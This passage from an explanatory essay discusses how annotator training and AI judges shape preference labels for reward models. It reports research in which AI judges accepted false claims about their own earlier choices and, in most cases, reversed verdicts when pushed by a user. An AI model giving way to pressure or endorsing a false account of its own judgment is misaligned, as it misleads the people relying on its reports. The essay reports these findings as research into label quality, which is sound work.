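When the screen showed each route's partial return or regret, people's choices moved towards whichever measure they saw, although nobody had told them to use it. Real annotators couldn't have this help, because calculating either measure requires knowing the true score. In a second experiment, the researchers trained ten people to judge by each measure and left another ten untrained. Both trained groups followed their measure more closely than the untrained group did.

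The reward model wasn't always better when labellers followed their training more closely. Labels from people trained in regret led to near-optimal driving more often than labels from the untrained group. Labels from people trained in partial return did comparatively poorly, even though those people had followed their instructions.

The training also carried over only partly to a different game with new scoring. People trained in partial return still followed that standard more than the untrained group did, but people trained in regret did not follow theirs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that applying regret, the harder standard, to an unfamiliar game tired people out. Changing only the question's wording had weaker effects, which were significant for only some standards and settings.

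The researchers say these methods change how people express their preferences but not the preferences themselves. This is a reasonable description of the game, where they had taught everyone what each coin and move was worth. An annotator comparing two messages of condolence has no such score to consult. If the guidelines tell her to put practical advice ahead of sympathy, her label may reflect only the guideline.

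Whether this is a problem again depends on the annotator's role. If a developer wants annotators to apply its own policy, the purpose of training is to teach them that standard. But when the developer wants to learn what people like, training is a problem because the labels will reflect what annotators were taught instead of their own preferences. Retest consistency can't show which of these the labels reflect, because someone who has memorised a rule will also give the same answer next week.

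A middle course is to explain what the question means without specifying the answer. Annotators asked to "judge how useful this would be to the person who asked" know whose interests to consider, but still have to decide whether advice or sympathy would be more useful. Eckman and colleagues cite research in which annotators relied too heavily on the examples in their instructions, so examples should be used carefully.

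Annotators may also follow a standard of their own without being trained to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the behaviour they thought it should have.

### Replacing annotators with AI judges

AI judges don't get bored, and they agree with one another more than people do. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, found that AI judges agreed on more than 90% of 300 samples, while human annotators agreed on nearly 80%. People and AI judges agreed with each other around 80% of the time, and one pairing reached 90%.

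But judges that share a bias will also agree with one another. Repeating a question is a poor test of an AI judge too, because a model set to choose its most likely answer will usually give the same answer again, whether or not that answer is well founded.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that if people's labels are non-attitudes, an AI judge's high agreement with them is meaningless. This can't be right if people were guessing at random between two responses, because a judge would then agree with them only about half the time. The argument is stronger if people and judges both favour longer responses, because they could then agree often without either assessing the content.

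AI judges did much worse at predicting what individual users wanted. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an AI judge with access to stored details about each user picked that user's preferred answer 59.6% of the time on pairs where the user had called one answer "much better". Users' inconsistency doesn't fully explain this result. When people judged such pairs again, they repeated 74% of their choices, so a perfect judge could match about 85% if their preferences were steady. A reward model trained on other users' choices reached 72.8%. The AI judges also chose personalised answers substantially more often than people did.

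*PRIMEAPE* found in 2026 that position bias also remains a problem. It is easier to handle in a model than in a person, because a developer can run the same comparison in both orders without the model remembering its earlier answer. Zhang and colleagues did this with their GPT-4o judge and, when the two verdicts conflicted, kept the one the model gave the higher probability. This labels nearly every pair, but a verdict that changes with the order suggests that the judge may have had little basis for choosing, so developers should record how often verdicts change.

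Wu tested whether AI judges would notice a false claim about their own choice. Each of 15 models compared 200 pairs of responses and explained its choices. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other response and asked why. Nine models accepted the false claim no more than 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33% of the time.

The models did far better than people, who let 91% of swaps pass, but the models' task was easier because they could still see both responses and their own explanation. When Wu had the models first answer with only a letter, four became significantly more likely to accept the false claim. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though its original answer was still in the conversation.

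Wu also told the models correctly what they had chosen, but added that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider. Among the 13 models for which this test ran properly, the median model gave way 91.4% of the time. An AI judge that labels each pair only once wouldn't face this pressure. The problem matters more if annotators discuss a pair with the judge before settling on a label. All 15 models date from 2024 or 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

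Even if pressure didn't affect an AI judge's labels, they might not match the public's preferences. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries which responses they preferred, and compared the values in those responses with the values in 21 language models' own English answers. The models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. The researchers didn't test whether models also favour those values when judging other responses. If the models do, replacing annotators with AI judges would leave out many of the people whose preferences the labels are supposed to record.
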